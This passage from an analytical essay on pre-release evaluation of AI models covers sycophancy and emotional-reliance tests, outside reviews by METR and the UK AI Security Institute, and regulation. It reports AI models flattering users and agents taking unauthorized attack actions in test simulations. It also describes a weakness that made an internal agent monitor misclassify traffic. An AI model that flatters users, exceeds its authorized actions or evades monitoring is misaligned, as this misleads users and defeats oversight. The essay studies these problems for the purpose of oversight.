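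For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.12 higher. With only one new signal added, the honest reply still scores 0.08 higher overall. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it.

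OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions should outweigh good metrics. It launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The metrics were also weaker evidence than they appeared, because both the model's training and its evaluation relied partly on users' ratings. A model that had learned to win users' approval was therefore likely to score well.

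OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. These are improvements, but OpenAI did not name a score that would stop a release.

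### Tests of sycophancy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, reported sycophancy scores for the models' replies to fixed conversations that resembled real use and could elicit sycophancy. On this measure, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and its reasoning version scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the standard version than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

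OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the test less independent, because a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring system recognizes. The results from real users are better evidence, since nobody chose those conversations to match the training. They could still miss subtle flattery if OpenAI scored the conversations in a similar way.

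Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, in its automated audits, Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions.

Anthropic has also studied sycophancy in a million real conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, the latter according to a passage quoted by Willison. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* adds that the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

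Anthropic wrote synthetic training conversations about relationships, based on the situations that most often led to sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it was less sycophantic in other areas too. This suggests the model learned something that applies beyond relationship guidance.

Rates of flattery depend on where the developer draws the line between flattery and support. A user who describes a quarrel with a partner gives only one side of it, so someone reading the transcript can't tell whether the model's reply, "you were right to be angry," is flattery or true.

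A model could get a perfect sycophancy score by contradicting everyone. Anthropic therefore checks for "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more wet blanket responses. A release criterion needs both measures, because otherwise a developer could fix one problem by causing the other.

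### Tests of emotional reliance

OpenAI first published a test of emotional reliance in October 2025. The test measures how often a model avoids replies that break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of ChatGPT's default model passed 50.7% of the time and the October 3 update passed 97.6%. OpenAI developed the update with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

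The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the old score.

Dependence tends to develop over many messages, so OpenAI now also has AI models play difficult users in long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports the share of replies that followed the rules on emotional reliance. It also includes the company's first tests against stricter standards for users under 18.

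| Model | Simulated long conversations | Tests for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The scores have not risen steadily. The share of bad replies in the simulated conversations rose from 1.1% for the June update to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable here. Small differences per reply add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 20 would be 20% for the June update (1 − 0.989^20) and 55% for Sol (1 − 0.961^20). Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, and these simulated users are much harder to handle than typical ones, so neither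 figure applies to ordinary use.

Sol's score on self-harm in the simulated conversations fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025, the company had also relied on a live trial to justify a release despite a warning from another source. The Sol trials are much better evidence because they measured undesirable replies instead of users' approval. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and a small trial could easily miss a change in them.

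OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra in six categories for users under 18: emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra also did better in the simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, did about as well in those conversations as the GPT-5.6 versions.

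OpenAI trains Astra to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also encourages them to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI ran the tests with these protections on. ChatGPT applies them only to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, so the scores don't cover teenagers who get the adult rules because ChatGPT mistakes them for adults.

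Anthropic's wellbeing tests show little recent change. In June 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5 that were similar to those of earlier models, with some declines on suicide and self-harm. In July, it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8.

OpenAI also replays real ChatGPT conversations, with the new model writing only the last reply. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that replies breaking OpenAI's mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Because the earlier replies stay the same, this method can't show whether the new model would have led the user to come back every night.

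### Effects on people over time

All these tests grade what the model writes. They don't measure whether users become lonelier, see less of their friends or make worse decisions. Measuring those effects requires following people for weeks or months.

Users' messages can give a rough idea of how many people might be affected. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is at least 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT harmed them. Some may have been isolated before they started using it, and some may have felt better because of it.

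In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice at first seemed to lead to less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

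The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to use it, so the finding about heavy use could mean either that heavy use makes people lonely or that lonely people use a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all was good or bad for the participants. By the sample-size rule used earlier for hiring, a trial with about 330 people per mode can reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. A smaller effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

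In a 2026 study, Anthropic searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment". The Decoder explains that a conversation is disempowering if it could impair someone's ability to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgments or act on their values. For example, if a user asks whether their partner is being manipulative, Claude could distort the user's view of the relationship by agreeing without asking questions, or write an angry message that the user sends unchanged.

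Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. The researchers used transcripts to judge the potential for harm and did not find out what users did afterwards. The partner in the example may really have been manipulative, and the user may have deleted the angry message.

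### When users prefer the flattering model

Developers want customers to like their models, and people often like being told they are right. In the disempowerment study, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A developer that chooses between two versions by user satisfaction may therefore pick the worse one.

Average satisfaction scores can fail to show the harm flattery does. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 users, 900 want help with spreadsheets and recipes and are equally happy with an honest or a flattering version of the model. The other 100 ask about a personal decision. The honest version satisfies 50 of them and the flattering version 80, so flattery raises overall satisfaction by three percentage points. If flattery also leads ten people to make a decision they regret a year later, the trial will have ended long before it could record that regret.

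Usage figures can mislead in the same way. In an engagement report, someone whose daily time with a chatbot rises from half an hour to three hours looks like a success, whether they spend the extra time learning Spanish or avoiding other people. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

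A developer shouldn't count user satisfaction as evidence that a model isn't sycophantic, because a sycophantic model would also satisfy users. Negative ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. To check for sycophancy, the developer could ask users again a month later whether the advice had helped, or have people who don't know the user compare the replies. Delayed ratings have their own bias, since the users who respond are probably the ones who liked the advice.

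### Companionship and the cost of limits

Some adults want a warm model and know what they are getting. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected. Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of models, recounts complaints that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic while GPT-4o had felt more human. OpenAI soon restored paying customers' access to GPT-4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the April withdrawal, had already acknowledged that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

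A housebound widower who talks to a model every evening may have no friends for it to replace. If the model keeps steering him toward a therapist he can't afford, he may end up with nobody to talk to. Treating his attachment as a symptom would also be patronizing when he considers the conversations one of the better parts of his day.

Strict limits would mostly affect people who don't need them. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are unusually attached, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 1,350 attached users and almost 20,000 others. About 94% of the people restricted would therefore not be unusually attached, and not all of the 1,350 who are would be worse off for it.

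However, a user's satisfaction isn't enough to decide the question, because someone who depends on a model may value it for that reason. The company also earns money from subscribers who can't bring themselves to leave. Limiting the model's behavior is therefore more reasonable than limiting the user's choices. A model can keep the widower company without telling him that nobody else understands him or making him feel guilty for logging off. OpenAI takes this approach with Astra, which should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Tighter rules are easier to justify for teenagers, who have less experience of relationships and less freedom to choose the people around them.

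A developer could test where to set the limits for adults by randomly assigning consenting users to a warmer or a more reserved version for several months, then comparing their loneliness and time spent with other people. By the same sample-size rule, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them easily, but the results could only inform later releases.

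## What outside reviewers can check

Most of the evidence about an unreleased model comes from the company that wants to release it. Outside reviewers can repeat some of the company's tests and look for gaps in its reasoning, but their findings depend on how much access the company gives them.

### Kinds of access

| Access | What a reviewer can judge | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | Wrong answers, flattery, cheating, skill at paid work, how well refusals hold | What the model can do without its safeguards |
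| An early version | The same things, but before the launch | Whether later training changed the results |
| A version without safeguards | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Whether the safeguards would stop an attacker |
| Internal logs and systems | Whether agents exceed their instructions in the company's own work, and whether its monitors notice | Activity that the company doesn't record |
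| Staff | How much AI speeds up research, and how the company reached its conclusions | Anything employees don't know or are afraid to say |

Anyone can repeat a test of the public model, but the result comes too late to affect the launch. METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, before Anthropic released it (METR, 2026). Seeing the reasoning lets a tester look for comments the model makes about being tested, which wouldn't appear in its answers.

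Deeper access makes it easier to find weaknesses in safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon describes tests of two older OpenAI products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The UK's AI Security Institute used versions that did not refuse requests and could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI improved its safeguards as a result. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

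A tester who can see why a filter missed one request needs fewer attempts to find another that gets through. If such a tester finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than the same result from someone who sees only refusals.

Some weaknesses are in the company's systems, not the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely to monitor that agent. METR could hardly have discovered this by questioning the model.

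### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the report's argument for this rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

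Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. If the risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor could raise the risk even if Anthropic trains and monitors it equally well.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only about 84% sure after reading a "low risk" conclusion. If the assessment missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same reader could be 97% sure.

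Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative.

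METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not. METR had extensive non-public data this time, so its doubt carries more weight than a guess made without that data would.

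### The UK institute's tests

On September 28, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target uses or will install later.

This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's tests, in which Astra usually stayed within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both could be right, because a model can get better at respecting one kind of limit and worse at another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's results would probably have expected the institute to find an improvement. The institute published its finding 25 days after OpenAI released Astra.

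The institute had already recorded unsanctioned actions by earlier models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 such actions in 122 test runs between July 25 and 28, by agents running on Claude Mythos 5 and Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

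The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it normally did, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. The 21% figure therefore doesn't apply to customers using Claude Fable 5, which has those safeguards. Anthropic writes that the actions affected real people and organizations, while eWeek reports that the institute identified no real-world harm. An agent can break into a system without damaging it, so both accounts may be true.

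The institute no longer enables internet access by default, and on October 1 it described further security changes. Tests without internet access protect outsiders, but they give the model more clues that its surroundings aren't real. They also make it harder to compare Astra's behavior in simulations with what Mythos 5 did on the open internet.

### What the law requires

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose their evidence, which government bodies can then check. The law doesn't require a developer to pass an outside test before releasing a model. The aim is to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules that could quickly become outdated.

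The law also covers models that a company does not release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The audit can reveal that a company is ignoring its own safety framework, but it won't necessarily fix a vaguely worded framework.

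The federal scheme is narrower. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they first release such a model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the scheme doesn't measure a model's effects on jobs or its users' judgment.

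Britain's testing is voluntary too. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended that approach but declined to rule out making testing a legal requirement, according to eWeek. In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government can interrupt a release. Its export-control directive of June 2026 ended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, though Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

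Export controls govern who may receive a technology, where they are and what they may use it for. This legal basis suggests that the government's criterion was who could get the model, not whether it had failed a particular safety test. A developer could meet every threshold in its own framework and still lose permission to offer a model abroad or to foreign users.

The timing was also bad for customers, who could have begun relying on Fable 5 in the three days before they lost it. The executive order's scheme would at least give the government a chance to raise such concerns before launch.

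### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised employee-like access too. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff this access. They received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

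Charnock and colleagues want such teams to work continuously and cover at least three areas: how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. The teams would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious unresolved problems to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that failed.

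A permanent team could also respond faster to an incident. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A team already in place could have settled its access rights before the attack.

#### Cost, secrecy and legal risk

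Companies have reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators close access. An evaluator who overhears a conversation about a new training method could take that knowledge to a job at a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervised access and waiting periods before evaluators can join a rival. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Anthropic's own researchers may be free to move straight to a competitor, so a well-designed waiting period could make an evaluator less of a risk than an employee.

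Written findings can also become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments stay voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this risk.

Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but they would also let companies leave when they expected bad results. An agreement could at least require the evaluators to announce that the company had withdrawn.

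Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Those who spend months inside one company can't test other companies' models before release, so deeper reviews at Anthropic could mean less scrutiny of other developers until evaluation groups grow.

#### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Under the stricter rules for financial auditors, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

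People who write about AI oversight also move between institutions, and it's harder to criticize a company that might be your next employer. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives the companies' risk summaries. This doesn't discredit their work, and the field has few experts.

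Judging by its published work, METR doesn't seem to be a captured reviewer. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned whether a threshold had been crossed. It also agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews, but that could be because the two are close or because Anthropic was right. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government acts on them.

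### Mandatory government testing

A government could make testing compulsory, as Microsoft proposes for the most advanced models. Cautious companies would then not be the only ones paying for it.

An obvious objection to government testing is that it would delay releases. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. If each had needed 30 days of government testing after the company finished its own, the tests would have added 90 days of delay over about five months. The delay would be much shorter if the government and the company tested at the same time, or if minor updates needed only a short check. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks anyway, which would have been enough time for a government test.

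A government's test may also be wrong. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. It also wants the government to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

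Keeping test questions secret is useful because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen. The government could still let independent experts inspect the questions, and it could publish the kinds of ability the questions measure.

Government testers can have conflicts of interest too. The NSA gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into them. A civilian agency might judge the danger differently, though it would still need the NSA's expertise.

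### Deadlines and control over publication

METR's three assessments of Anthropic in autumn 2026 had very different terms.

| Published | Access | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, tests of Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| October 20, misalignment review | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact | No redactions or changed conclusions |
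| November 5, pace of AI research | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR worked on the September tests without pay, which removes one reason to please the company. But it had ten business days, which is little time to study a new model.

A company's veto over publishing a review matters even if the company doesn't use it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them unfavorable, and blocks two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, one of them unfavorable, so the share of unfavorable reviews falls from 30% to 12.5% even though every published review is accurate. METR's statement that Anthropic changed none of its conclusions helps readers judge the October review, but they also need to know how many reviews were never published.

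The November assessment had better formal terms. Anthropic could not veto METR's risk analysis, and METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers little of the evidence behind those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

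The reason for the redactions is sensible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a review by other experts would be especially useful. Anthropic could let a second group examine the full evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees with METR.

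Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. With such statements, readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

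The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't settle the dispute without knowing what information the dismissed employees shared and what OpenAI had authorized. A company may need to discipline staff who give away secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees may respond to the dismissals by telling evaluators less. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell evaluators on site about concerns they haven't raised with management. They are less likely to do so if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired.

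A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may tell the evaluators. It could also promise not to punish anyone for sharing information within those limits, and have someone outside management hear disputes.

### Jobs and overreliance

Official and embedded reviewers mostly examine the same dangers that the companies' safety frameworks cover. METR has focused on misalignment and AI research, the UK institute's published tests of frontier models have focused on cyberattacks and biological safeguards, and the executive order focuses on cyber capabilities. Charnock and colleagues propose three areas for embedded teams, none of which includes job losses or misplaced trust.

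Academics and independent testers study both, but usually with public models after release. To study overreliance before a launch, they would need the finished product a few weeks early. A version without safeguards would be of little use.

Embedded evaluators could learn more from a company's records, such as how long users take to approve an agent's requests. If most users approved a 40-line command within a second, most of them couldn't have read it. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the users' names or the rest of their conversations.

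Usage records could also show which customers are starting to hand whole tasks to a model, months before the change appears in employment statistics. To study this, a labor economist would need access to the records and perhaps to customers' hiring plans. Customers might refuse, because the records could reveal to competitors how they run their business, or to their own employees which jobs will be automated next.
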